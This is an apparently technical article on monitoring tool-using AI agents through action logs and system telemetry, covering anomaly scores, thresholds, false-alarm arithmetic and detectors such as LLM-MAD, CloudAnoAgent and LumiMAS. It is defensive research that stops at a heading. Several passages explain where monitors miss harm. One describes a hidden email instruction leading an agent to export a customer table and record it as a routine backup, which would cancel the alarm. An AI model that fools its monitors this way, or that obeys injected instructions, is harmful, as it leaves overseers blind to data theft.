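# Detecting anomalous behaviour of tool-using AI agents from action logs and system telemetry

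## What is recorded while an agent runs, and how anomalies are found without failure labels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. It searches a database, runs a command or sends a message, then reads the result and picks its next step. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and office work, often with nobody watching each step. Anomaly detection is one way to monitor them automatically. Software learns from records of past runs what an ordinary run looks like, then raises an alarm when a new run departs from that pattern.

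The technique is much older than agents. Cloud operators use it to find failing servers and slow databases as part of AIOps, the use of machine learning to detect and diagnose faults in cloud and IT services. Agents add a difficulty that is rarely a problem with servers, because an agent can do something wrong, such as sending a customer's file to the wrong person, while every machine involved works properly. Whether detectors built to find broken services can also find an agent misusing working ones depends first on what the records contain.

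### The two records of one run

The action log records, in order, an agent's messages and tool calls, including each call's arguments and result. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a function, command or outside service. The log comes from either the agent's own software or a gateway that relays traffic between the agent and its tools. System telemetry measures the machines and services the agent uses. It covers processor load, network traffic, latency, and system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system for files and connections.

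In this example, a customer asks an online shop's support agent whether the refund for a returned kettle has gone out. The agent looks up the customer, looks up the order and sends a reply. The names and figures below are illustrative. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. The model runs again before each later call, but the table omits those runs.

| Step | Action log | System telemetry |
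|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | Run identifier, time, text of the customer's message | One incoming connection, processor almost idle |
| Model picks a tool | Model name, 900 tokens in, 40 out, chosen tool | Two seconds waiting for the model provider, processor almost idle |
| Customer lookup | `lookup_customer`; argument: email address; result: customer 5127 | Database query of 40 ms, 2 KB read |
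| Order lookup | `lookup_order`; argument: customer 5127; result: refund paid on 3 October | Database query of 55 ms, 4 KB read |
| Reply | `send_reply`; arguments: address and text; result: accepted | New connection to the mail server for 180 ms, 3 KB sent |

An investigator with only the telemetry would know that 3 KB went to a mail server, but not what the reply said about refunds. With only the action log, the investigator could read the reply but would have to trust that the agent's software had logged everything that left the machine.

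Monitoring software commonly joins such records into traces. A trace is the record of one complete run, and a span is one timed operation within it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share, supports traces alongside logs and metrics (measurements such as memory use at a given moment). In the examples in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span holds its start and end times and identifiers for itself, its trace and its parent span. The root span has no parent and covers the whole operation. The support agent's root span would have the model calls and the three tool calls as its children. Services can pass identifiers along with a request, so the database's span for a query can appear under the agent's lookup even though a different machine wrote it. A log line usually lacks that context, and OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes logs as far more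 useful once they belong to a span.

Each span also has a status, and the status names can be misleading. Unset, the default, means the operation finished without an error. Error means something failed, such as a server answering with code 500. Ok means a developer explicitly marked the operation as successful. A reply sent to the wrong customer is still recorded as Unset, because the operation finished without an error.

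By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents leave out the content of messages and tool calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for each agent invocation, with fields for the agent's name, the model and the token counts. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the span for a single tool call, which records the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if the call failed, the type of error. The tool call's arguments and result are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Model instructions, inputs and outputs are also left out by default because they are bulky and often private. Under these defaults, the support agent's trace would show that `send_reply` ran for 180 ms without an error, but not the address it sent the reply to. A detector can learn timing, order and token counts from such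 a trace, but these will not reveal that a reply went to the wrong person.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository for them. Boyu Wang (2026), in the vendor blog post *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Some field names are therefore likely to change, and a detector fitted only to the old names could flag a renamed field as a fault.

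Developers also differ in what they log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly hold inputs, outputs, timings and context, while fewer hold the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. The missing permissions are probably the bigger gap for safety, because unsafe behaviour means agent actions that cause harm or exceed what somebody authorised, and nobody can check an action against its authorisation if the log omits permissions. Most logging approaches in the survey work from inside the agent's framework, which gives them rich context but limits them to what the framework exposes. A smaller group captures activity at gateways or, like the tool AgentSight, at the operating system. These approaches catch events the framework never reports, but then need to work out which agent action caused them.

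*AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 98.5% of memory bursts occurred during tool calls, while memory use stayed low and stable when the model was reasoning. Memory use could change by 2.9 GB within one second. Even among calls to the same tool, the Bash shell, peak memory varied 13.7-fold depending on the command, from 291 MB in one software project to 4 GB in another.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found that resource use differs clearly between kinds of work. Agents that answer questions from a local document index keep the processor steadily busy. Web-search agents use little processor time because they spend most of their time waiting for remote services. Coding agents' resource use varies from request to request, with peak memory two to four times the average. Tool calls also vary with the framework. In *AgentLens* (2026), Python accounted for 55% of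 tool calls under the SmoLAgents framework, while under Agno and CAMEL just over half the calls ran through the framework's own wrappers.

The mean processor load across a web-search agent and a document-index agent describes neither of them. A sensible baseline therefore treats each tool or task separately and uses the action log to mark when each call began and ended. *PeakBench* (2026), a benchmark of resource-aware tool use, profiles tools in roughly this way. It runs each tool in an instrumented sandbox on three different valid inputs and records duration along with processor, memory, graphics-processor, network and disk use. Three inputs are enough for a rough profile but too few to show how much ordinary calls vary.

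### Learning from ordinary runs

Failures are hard to learn from because they may be rare, someone has to read long logs to label them, and new failures may not resemble earlier ones. *TrajAD* (2026) identifies the lack of datasets that contrast normal with anomalous agent runs as a main obstacle. It builds such a dataset and fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on it.

Normal-only training fits a detector only to ordinary runs, so it needs no labelled failures. The engineer turns each past run or step into numbers (calls per minute, kilobytes sent, which tool followed which) and fits a model to their usual patterns. The detector then gives each new run or step an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from those patterns.

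Doing without failure labels saves some work, but somebody still has to decide which runs count as ordinary. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs, so it requires some way of knowing that a run succeeded. Treating all past runs as ordinary avoids that check, but if an agent has been leaking data unnoticed for months, a detector fitted to those months will treat the leak as normal.

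Detectors differ a good deal in how they compute the score. The oldest approach measures distance from the average. For one measurement that is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several at once the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of how the measurements move together:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of measurements for the new run, $\mu$ is the list of their averages over ordinary runs, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. The method takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it treats normal behaviour as a single cluster, so it suits one tool doing one job better than an agent that alternates between waiting and heavy computation.

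Reconstruction error makes no such assumption about shape. An autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle, compresses perhaps forty measurements into five numbers and then rebuilds the forty from them. Because it is trained only on ordinary runs, it learns their regularities and rebuilds runs that break them less accurately. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. GUARDIAN, one of the detectors surveyed by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) in *Agent System Operations*, applies this to groups of agents. It represents the agents and their links as a graph, compresses and rebuilds the graph, and looks for anomalies in the reconstruction score. The known weakness is that a large enough network may learn to rebuild almost anything, including anomalous runs, which then get low scores.

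A detector based on prediction error reads a run up to some step, predicts what comes next and compares the prediction with what happened. For a numerical measurement, the score can be the squared difference. For a tool call, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the call the agent made. If the detector gives `send_reply` a probability of 0.9 after `lookup_order`, and `export_customers` a probability of 0.001, the reply scores about 0.1 and the export about 6.9. Each step is scored as it happens, so the detector can raise an alarm before the run ends. The method works less well for an agent with many legitimate routes through a task, because every next step is somewhat surprising and a bad one stands out less.

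### Setting the threshold

A detector raises an alarm when a run's score passes a threshold. The usual way to set the threshold without examples of failures is to hold back some ordinary runs, score them, and choose the value that 99% of them stay below. If future ordinary runs resemble the sample, about 1% of them will trigger an alarm, and this share is the detector's false-alarm rate. Lower rates need more data. With 1,000 held-back runs, ten lie above a 99% threshold, but a threshold meant to flag one run in a thousand depends on a single run.

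The procedure so far uses no examples of failure, so it cannot estimate how many failures the detector will catch. It also cannot settle which measurements to include or which score to use, because a detector that ignores everything important can still have a 1% false-alarm rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that supervised detectors need labels for both training and model selection. Training only on normal runs removes the need for labels in training, but mostly not in model selection.

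Labelled cases can come from people reading logs or from fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault in a test run so that the correct label is known in advance. Injection takes much less work, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

Unchecked assumptions about a detector's accuracy can be badly wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) analyses the escalation of doubtful cases to a judge, a language model that assesses them. The analysis assumed that the judge would detect 90% of failures with 2% false alarms, but on 161 labelled prompts the real judge detected 54.8%, with 5.2% false alarms.

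### A departure visible only in both records

Combining the two records can expose a run that each of them would pass. Take calls per minute, from the action log, and outbound data, from the system telemetry. In ordinary runs the two rise and fall together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. After standardising, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

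$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $z_1$ stands for calls and $z_2$ for outbound data. Suppose a run comes in at −1 for calls and +2 for data. Neither value would alarm anyone, since about one ordinary run in twenty lies at least two standard deviations from the average. Together they give

$$D^2 = \frac{1 + 3.6 + 4}{0.19} \approx 45$$

If the measurements follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), 99% of ordinary runs have values below 9.2. This run's value is about five times that threshold.

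The suspicious run scores high because it sent far more data than its number of calls would predict. A run with slightly fewer calls than usual should also send slightly less data, at about −0.9, and ordinary runs vary around that value with a standard deviation of only 0.44. The actual figure of +2 is more than six of those deviations too high. A run at +2 on both measures scores only 4.2 and passes, because a busy agent is expected to send a lot of data. If the two measures were uncorrelated, the suspicious run would have scored 5 and passed as well.

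A contextual anomaly is an event whose values are normal in themselves but abnormal in the circumstances. Detectors for cloud services look for such events by using neural networks to analyse logs and metrics together. For agents, the exact threshold of 9.2 may be unreliable because it comes from a statistical table that assumes a bell curve, and memory use that jumps by gigabytes in a second does not follow one. A threshold taken from held-out runs is safer.

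### Anomalous and unsafe are different things

The run that sent too much data might be a theft, or it might be a response to a customer who asked for ten years of invoices in one file. The score measures rarity, so it can be high for a harmless run and low for a harmful one, as four runs of the support agent illustrate.

| | Looks ordinary | Looks anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The agent finds the kettle order and confirms the refund | A customer asks for ten years of invoices, and the agent makes forty lookups and sends a large file |
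| Unsafe | The agent sends the kettle reply, home address included, to another customer with the same surname | A hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to export the customer table to an outside address |

Detectors that look for rare behaviour are well suited to catching the export, but they will probably flag the invoices too. The misdirected kettle reply is hard for them to catch because it uses the same tools in the same order, and the same 3 KB, as a normal reply.

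Wang, Pei and colleagues describe two wrong runs in which every call succeeds. A medical scheduling agent, instructed to keep an existing appointment until it has confirmed a new one, cancels first and then finds no free slot. An expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. They argue that conventional log and trace monitoring misses such failures of meaning, which seems right for monitoring that looks only at errors and delays. A detector that had learned the order of calls might well catch the early cancellation, because ordinary runs confirm before they cancel. The sightseeing claim is harder to detect because it follows the same path as an honest claim and differs only in content. Omissions are difficult for a similar reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* notes that an omission barely changes the structure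 of a run, because the remaining text and tool use are ordinary.

A claim that a method "detects anomalies in agents" can mean two different things. Wang, Pei and colleagues use "anomaly" for any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, which includes the sightseeing tour. In the statistical sense, an anomaly is a departure from the usual pattern, whether harmful or harmless, and the tour is not one.

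Unsafe actions also leave less time to respond than ordinary faults do. In an experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues on 96 test runs, repairing failed runs after they ended raised the share of functionally correct results from 25% to 99%. The share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because a change to the wrong order left a record that no repair could erase. Interrupting runs midway, when a detector was confident that something had gone wrong, raised that share to 87.5%. Most of the gain in safety thus came from intervening earlier, and the remaining failures were harmful actions that became irreversible before the next check.

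### Precision, recall and the arithmetic of rare events

Recall is the share of unsafe runs that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so a single pair of figures depends on the threshold chosen.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites work by Advani on agent runs that falsely appear successful, in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies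 exceeded 0.65.

Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe runs are, while AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate do not. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, 10 of them unsafe, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector catches 9 of the 10 unsafe runs and also flags 5% of the 9,990 normal runs, or about 500 false alarms. Precision is 9 in 509, just under 2%. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 42 hours a day reading logs.

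The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be genuine at the same recall. Published rates can be much higher. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a supervised classifier, trained on synthetic OpenTelemetry traces, that flagged 66.7% of benign data. At the imaginary company, that rate would produce more than 6,600 false alarms a day.

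Small tests also cannot show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. The detector of Wang, Pei and colleagues flagged all 72 faulty runs in their experiment and none of the 24 clean ones, which is perfect precision and recall. But three quarters of those runs were faulty, compared with one in a thousand at the company. With no false alarms in 24 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, which would mean well over a thousand false alarms a day at the company. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 independent clean runs without a false alarm.

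The false-alarm problem is worse for detectors that score every step. If each step of a normal run has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, a 20-step run has an 18% chance of triggering at least one. False-alarm rates per step should therefore not be compared with rates per run when reading different papers.

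## Detectors built for cloud services: combining logs with metrics

The first deep-learning detectors for cloud services learned the normal sequence of entries in a log, and researchers later added metrics and traces. Anyone using these detectors to monitor agents needs to know the assumptions behind them.

### From DeepLog to language models

A program writes its log through a limited number of print statements. Each statement repeats the same wording, but values such as the number in "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" can change. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls the constant wording a log key. The paper's detector, also named DeepLog, treats the sequence of keys as a kind of language and learns which key tends to follow which.

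DeepLog uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward. The network takes the last $h$ keys and estimates the probability of every key that could come next:

$$P(m_t = k_i \mid m_{t-h}, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the next key in the log and $k_i$ is one of the keys the program can write. DeepLog ranks the possible keys by probability, accepts the new entry if its key is among the top $g$, and otherwise raises an alarm. Usually $g$ has to be more than 1 because several next keys can be normal. For example, a service connecting to a host may log either that it is waiting or that it has connected.

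When an entry has an expected key, DeepLog also checks its values. It has a separate model for each key, covering the numbers in the message and the time since the previous entry. If releasing a network normally takes under a second but this time takes forty seconds, DeepLog can raise an alarm even though the events came in the right order.

Du and colleagues trained DeepLog only on normal log entries. For HDFS, the file system of the Hadoop data-processing software, they used less than 1% of the entries for training and report almost 100% accuracy on the rest.

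A detector that uses only keys has trouble when a software update rewords a message, because the new wording is an unknown key. According to *Experience Report* (2021), two groups responded in 2019 by adding the meaning of the log text, which helps a detector handle messages it hasn't seen before. DabLog, the detector in *Recomposition vs. Prediction* (2020), instead learns to compress and rebuild a sequence of events rather than predict the next one. On HDFS logs, it raised 1,790 fewer false alarms and found 1,982 more true anomalies than a baseline that predicts the next event.

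Researchers next turned to pretrained language models. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply these models to log analysis, and anomaly detection was one of the two most common tasks. The paper lists changing log formats and rare events among the open problems.

Better log analysis does not help with faults that leave little trace in the logs. *Confidence-Guided Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer for Multimodal Anomaly Detection in Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that log events may become sparse or stop as a fault develops, while performance metrics move further from normal. Combining logs with metrics is awkward because metrics are numbers collected at regular intervals, while log messages are text that arrives whenever a program writes it. Counting messages per second would turn the logs into regular numbers too, but would lose what the messages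 mean.

### How LLM-MAD combines three kinds of data

*Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes LLM-MAD, a detector that combines metrics, logs and traces to monitor microservice systems. These systems are applications split into many small services that call one another.

LLM-MAD first turns each second of operation into three lists of numbers. The metrics list joins the readings from every machine or container, so 12 containers with seven metrics each give 84 numbers. For the trace list, LLM-MAD groups spans by calling service, called service and operation, and computes statistics of each group's durations, such as the median.

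The log list takes more work. A parser reduces each message to a template, much like a DeepLog key, with placeholders for the changing values. Word2Vec, a method that gives words with similar uses similar numbers, then turns each word of the template into 64 numbers. LLM-MAD averages these over the words of a template and adds up the templates that appeared in that second:

$$x_t^{\text{log}} = \sum_{\tau \in S_t} \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{w \in \tau} \text{Word2Vec}(w)$$

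where $S_t$ is the set of templates seen in second $t$ and $|\tau|$ is the number of words in template $\tau$. The result keeps some of the meaning, but a template that appears five hundred times in a second counts the same as one that appears once.

After rescaling the numbers, a small network smooths each series over time and converts each list into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. That is the width that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, expects for each word. LLM-MAD then interleaves the embeddings in order of time:

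$$[\,m_1, l_1, s_1,\; m_2, l_2, s_2,\; \dots,\; m_{20}, l_{20}, s_{20}\,]$$

with $m$ for metrics, $l$ for logs and $s$ for spans. A 20-second window thus becomes a sequence of 60 items, which GPT-2 processes as it would a sentence of 60 words. Each position can draw on everything before it, so a log message in one second can change the forecast for the processor load in the next.

For LLM-MAD, Tang and colleagues removed GPT-2's vocabulary and the layer that picks words, froze the remaining weights and added small trainable adapters, so training changes only about 0.3% of the parameters. GPT-2 therefore never processes log messages as text, and serves as a general predictor of sequences. When the larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 replaced GPT-2, LLM-MAD caught more anomalies but raised more false alarms, and its overall scores fell on all three test datasets.

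At the output, LLM-MAD separates the sequence into metrics, logs and traces again. Each kind of data has its own reconstruction head, a final layer that converts the 768 numbers back into that kind's original list. With a single shared output, a fault visible only in the logs could disappear among normal metrics and traces. The score for each kind of data is the squared error of its forecast:

$$A_t^{(k)} = \lVert \hat{x}_t^{(k)} - x_t^{(k)} \rVert^2, \qquad k \in \{\text{metrics}, \text{logs}, \text{traces}\}$$

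where $\hat{x}_t^{(k)}$ is the forecast from earlier data and $x_t^{(k)}$ is what happened. The first ten seconds of each window only provide context, and LLM-MAD scores the last ten. It raises an alarm if any one of the three scores passes its threshold.

LLM-MAD uses prediction, as DeepLog did. Tang and colleagues preferred prediction to reconstruction because a network cannot forecast an unseen second just by copying its input.

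### Results on injected faults

Tang and colleagues tested LLM-MAD on three datasets with injected faults. SocialNetwork and TrainTicket are benchmark applications, and their faults are overloaded processors, network delays and lost packets. MSDS comes from a cloud system built on OpenStack, and its faults include restarted containers and failing service interfaces. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

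| Detector | Data used | SocialNetwork | TrainTicket | MSDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-MAD | Metrics, logs, traces | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.885 |
| FUSION | Metrics, logs, traces | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.876 |
| Triple | Metrics, logs, traces | 0.872 | 0.816 | 0.848 |
| DeepTraLog | Logs, traces | 0.806 | 0.755 | 0.792 |
| SCWarn | Metrics, logs | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| AnomalyTransformer | Metrics | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
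| LogAnomaly | Logs | 0.713 | 0.692 | 0.648 |
| TraceAnomaly | Traces | 0.531 | 0.647 | 0.677 |

Detectors that use three kinds of data beat those that use two, which beat those that use one. LLM-MAD leads FUSION by 0.9 to 3.1 points, much less than these gaps. FUSION's published F1 on SocialNetwork is wrong, because it is higher than both its precision (0.879) and its recall (0.897), and those two figures give an F1 of 0.888.

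When Tang and colleagues replaced LLM-MAD's any-one-of-three rule with a majority vote, recall fell from 0.938 to 0.652 on SocialNetwork and from 0.899 to 0.557 on MSDS. They conclude that failures often show up in only one kind of data. Training the model to rebuild the current second's data instead of forecasting the next second's lowered F1 by 3.5 to 8.7 points. Leaving out the logs lowered it by 3.8 to 8.5 points, and leaving out the metrics by 8.4 to 12.4. Metrics probably mattered more because of the faults chosen, since an overloaded processor is bound to show up in the processor readings.

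In daily operation, precision would probably be lower than in these tests. The test data for SocialNetwork and TrainTicket come entirely from periods with injected faults, whereas a real service runs normally most of the time. The any-one-of-three rule also increases false alarms. If each threshold flags 1% of normal seconds, the three together could flag up to 3%, or about 2,600 seconds a day.

Tang and colleagues call LLM-MAD unsupervised because it trains on normal data, but they chose its threshold using validation data that include anomalies. This may have mattered little, because the GPT-2 version gets the same scores with a fixed 99th-percentile threshold. But an operator without labelled anomalies would not have known in advance that the fixed threshold would work as well.

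### When a log entry explains an alarming metric

LLM-MAD raises an alarm whenever the metrics stray far enough from its forecast, regardless of what is in the logs. If the training data contained no nightly backups, the first one would probably trigger an alarm, even if a log entry recorded that a backup had started. Zou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, built a benchmark, CloudAnoBench, around such cases. Each of its 1,252 cases pairs metrics with log entries from the same seven-and-a-half-minute period. The cases cover 28 anomalous scenarios, from memory leaks to ransomware, and 16 normal scenarios that look anomalous, such as video conversion and end-of-month accounting.

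A full backup and a data theft look similar in the metrics because both sharply increase processor load, disk activity and outbound traffic, but they leave different logs. A backup job leaves entries about the backup. In the benchmark's published example of a theft, somebody logs in to a database administrator's account with a valid key and reads the server's password file and an application's credentials. A query then selects the whole table of credit-card details, about 1.6 million rows, and the server opens a connection to an outside address.

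Zou and colleagues synthesised the data because running ransomware or cryptocurrency miners on real servers would be dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, wrote and ran code that generated 90 rows of metrics per case, using shapes such as a sudden spike or a gradual rise. It then wrote 40 to 80 log entries with matching times. Zou and colleagues instructed it to mix in harmless background events and never to describe the metrics in the log. OpenAI's GPT-4o filtered out poor or inconsistent cases, and human reviewers judged the samples it had flagged.

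Their own detector, CloudAnoAgent, divides the work among three language-model prompts. The first checks the metrics for anything unusual. If it reports something, the second rates the log entries from the same period as low, medium or high concern. The third combines the two results. If the metrics look anomalous but the log is of low concern, the third prompt also checks the log for a harmless explanation, such as a scheduled backup, and classifies the case as normal if it finds one.

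A rule-based check then tests the verdict against a list of known scenarios. For cryptocurrency mining, it requires processor use above 85% in at least 24 of the last 30 readings and at least six different words in the log that suggest mining, such as the name of a mining program. If the data do not meet these rules, CloudAnoAgent tries the other scenarios on the list.

| Method | Input | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
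|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Metrics | 65.2% | 77.0% | 56.8% |
| K-means clustering | Metrics | 98.1% | 100% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | Metrics and logs | 88.4% | 52.9% | 76.1% |
| CloudAnoAgent (GPT-4o), without rules | Metrics and logs | 93.6% | 10.4% | 92.5% |
| CloudAnoAgent (GPT-4o), with rules | Metrics and logs | 95.6% | 9.3% | 94.0% |

K-means flagged every normal case as anomalous and still got an F1 of almost 70%. The published rates imply that about 55% of the cases are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every case would score about 71%. The false-alarm rate is therefore more informative than F1 here. The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because they used only the metrics, while the evidence that a case is normal is in the log.

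The single GPT-4o prompt included the log, but GPT-4o still flagged more than half the normal cases. Splitting the work across several prompts reduced the share to about a tenth, and adding the rules lowered it only slightly further. Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the prompts. CloudAnoAgent's third prompt has the model look for harmless explanations and prioritise avoiding false alarms, while the published example of the single prompt only has it judge whether the case is anomalous.

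The task is probably easier with synthetic data than it would be on real servers. A model wrote each log to fit a described scenario, and CloudAnoAgent's rules check for signs of the same scenarios. GPT-4o, which gave CloudAnoAgent its best results, also helped to filter the cases. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may be sensitive to the behaviour of the models that produced it.

### Simple log methods

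Simple statistical methods might do better if they were given the logs. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) tests four of them on seven log datasets, in 672 combinations of dataset, method and data preparation. K-means scores an entry by its distance from the nearest cluster of training entries. Isolation forest counts the random splits needed to separate an entry from the rest, since unusual entries need fewer. The rarity model scores messages by how rare their words were in the training data, and the out-of-vocabulary detector counts words that never occurred in it.

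The results depended more on the dataset than on the method. Average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across datasets, but only from 0.57 to 0.66 across methods. The out-of-vocabulary detector was nearly perfect in some runs on Liberty, a set of supercomputer logs in which failures produce new messages. It did badly on LO2Token, a set of logs from a login service, because the messages typical of its failures also appear in normal runs, though less often.

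Removing anomalies from the training data raised average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70. The benefit was largest on Spirit, another set of supercomputer logs, where anomalous lines outnumber normal ones. When the anomalies were left in, most runs on Spirit did worse than random guessing.

Nyyssölä and colleagues did not run any deep learning models, but they cite F1 scores for LogAnomaly of 0.96 on BGL, a third set of supercomputer logs, and 0.95 on HDFS. Their own simple methods averaged 0.28 and 0.57 on these datasets, even with thresholds chosen using labels. These averages include many poor combinations, so they understate what a well-chosen simple method can do. The deep models are ahead on published figures, but the study does not show how large any gap would be under equal conditions.

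DeepLog scored almost 100% on HDFS, but HDFS was the easiest of the seven datasets because its labelled anomalies are mostly just rare. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on a harder log, let alone an agent's. The simple methods have a clearer advantage in speed. Apart from isolation forest, they generally trained and scored millions of log lines within about ten seconds, not counting the time to prepare the data.

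### What these detectors assume, and what agents break

Du and colleagues assume a fixed set of log keys, because a program has a fixed number of print statements. An agent's tools also form a fixed list, but their arguments can contain almost anything. When a tool runs shell commands or Python code, the argument determines what the agent does. A parser that replaces changing values with placeholders could therefore give the same template to deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database.

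DeepLog also relies on programs following strict logic, so the order of events repeats. This assumption is weaker for agents because a language model chooses each step. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, describes agents that select tools and change their plans as new evidence comes in. An engineer could raise DeepLog's $g$ to allow for the many legitimate routes through a task, but the support agent in the kettle example has only three tools, so $g = 3$ would accept any call it made. An agent that only answers refund questions may still be almost as regular as an ordinary service, but a coding agent is likely to vary far more.

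Detectors that forecast metrics need load to follow a learnable pattern. *AgentCgroup* found that a single tool call by an agent can change memory use by gigabytes within a second, which makes load harder to forecast. Combining logs with metrics should help, because the detector can use a log entry for the start of a test suite to predict the jump in memory use. This would require logs that record which command ran and training data that contains enough similar commands.

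The most important assumption for safety is that a problem will disturb performance or the log's pattern. Du and colleagues limit their claims about attacks to attacks that cause such disturbances or that another security tool has logged. Cloud detectors have a reasonable chance of finding agent failures that cause these disturbances, such as timeouts, crashes and endless retries.

Both detectors could miss a reply sent to the wrong customer. If a placeholder replaces the address in the log, LLM-MAD receives practically the same input as for a correct reply, so no threshold can separate the two. CloudAnoAgent can read the address, but in its published design it checks the log only after the metrics look unusual. Two of CloudAnoBench's anomalous scenarios, a hidden backdoor and a drifting clock, have no expected sign in the metrics, so this design could miss them too.

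Cloud detectors also depend on accurate logs. Du and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the log or the code that writes it. CloudAnoAgent depends on this even more, because a harmless explanation in the log can cancel an alarm. When the cause is a backup, the backup software writes that explanation. But an agent's action log also contains the agent's messages and text from emails and web pages written by outsiders. If a hidden instruction in that text leads the agent to export the customer table, the agent may record the export as a routine backup, and CloudAnoAgent could then cancel the alarm. Such a detector should accept an explanation only from a record that the agent cannot write to, such as the backup scheduler's log.

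## LumiMAS: a detector trained on the logs of a multi-agent application

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the logs of AI agents, whereas the cloud detectors were trained on the logs of ordinary software. Their system, LumiMAS, monitors multi-agent applications, in which several agents share a task and pass results to one another. In one of their test applications, three agents plan a seven-day trip. A mistake by the first agent can spread to the other two, so LumiMAS scores the whole run rather than each agent. If the score is too high, two language-model agents then try to work out what went wrong and which agent started it.

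### What LumiMAS records

LumiMAS writes a log entry when the application or an agent starts or finishes, at every model call and tool call, and when an error occurs. Model-call entries record the input, output, duration and token counts. Tool-call entries record the tool's name, input and output, and how often the agent has used the tool. The same entry types work for CrewAI and LangGraph, two popular frameworks for building multi-agent applications.

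LumiMAS computes 35 operational features for each agent from these entries, including total duration, gaps between steps, token counts, the number of different tools used, failed tool calls and repeated actions. To capture meaning, it converts each output of the language model into a list of 384 numbers using a sentence transformer, a small network that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. This list reflects a tool's result only indirectly, through what the model writes after receiving it.

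None of the 35 features measures the host machine. The log records the operating system and Python version, but not processor load, memory, disk use or network traffic. Solomon and colleagues label six of the features "system", but these measure things such as the model's processing time per token and the length of the input. An overloaded machine would lengthen the durations, but so would a slow model provider. No feature would show a tool's program opening an unexpected network connection. LumiMAS combines two views of the action log and uses no system telemetry apart from timings taken by the agent software.

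### Three autoencoders and a threshold

LumiMAS scores runs by reconstruction error. One autoencoder handles the operational features and another the semantic ones, and both use LSTM layers to read a run in order. In the trip planner, the operational autoencoder compresses its sequence to 64 numbers and the semantic one compresses its own to 32. A third autoencoder takes these 96 numbers together, compresses them to 80 and rebuilds them. The combined score is

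$$A = \frac{1}{96}\,\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2, \qquad z = [\,z^{\text{op}},\, z^{\text{sem}}\,]$$

where $z^{\text{op}}$ and $z^{\text{sem}}$ are the two compressed lists and $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt version of both. The combined detector never compares its output with the original features. If the first two autoencoders discard an oddity while compressing a run, the third cannot recover it.

Each application has its own detector, trained on more than 2,000 simulated ordinary runs. As with LLM-MAD, setting the threshold required labelled failures. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on 200 validation runs, half of which were failures.

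### Results against language-model judges

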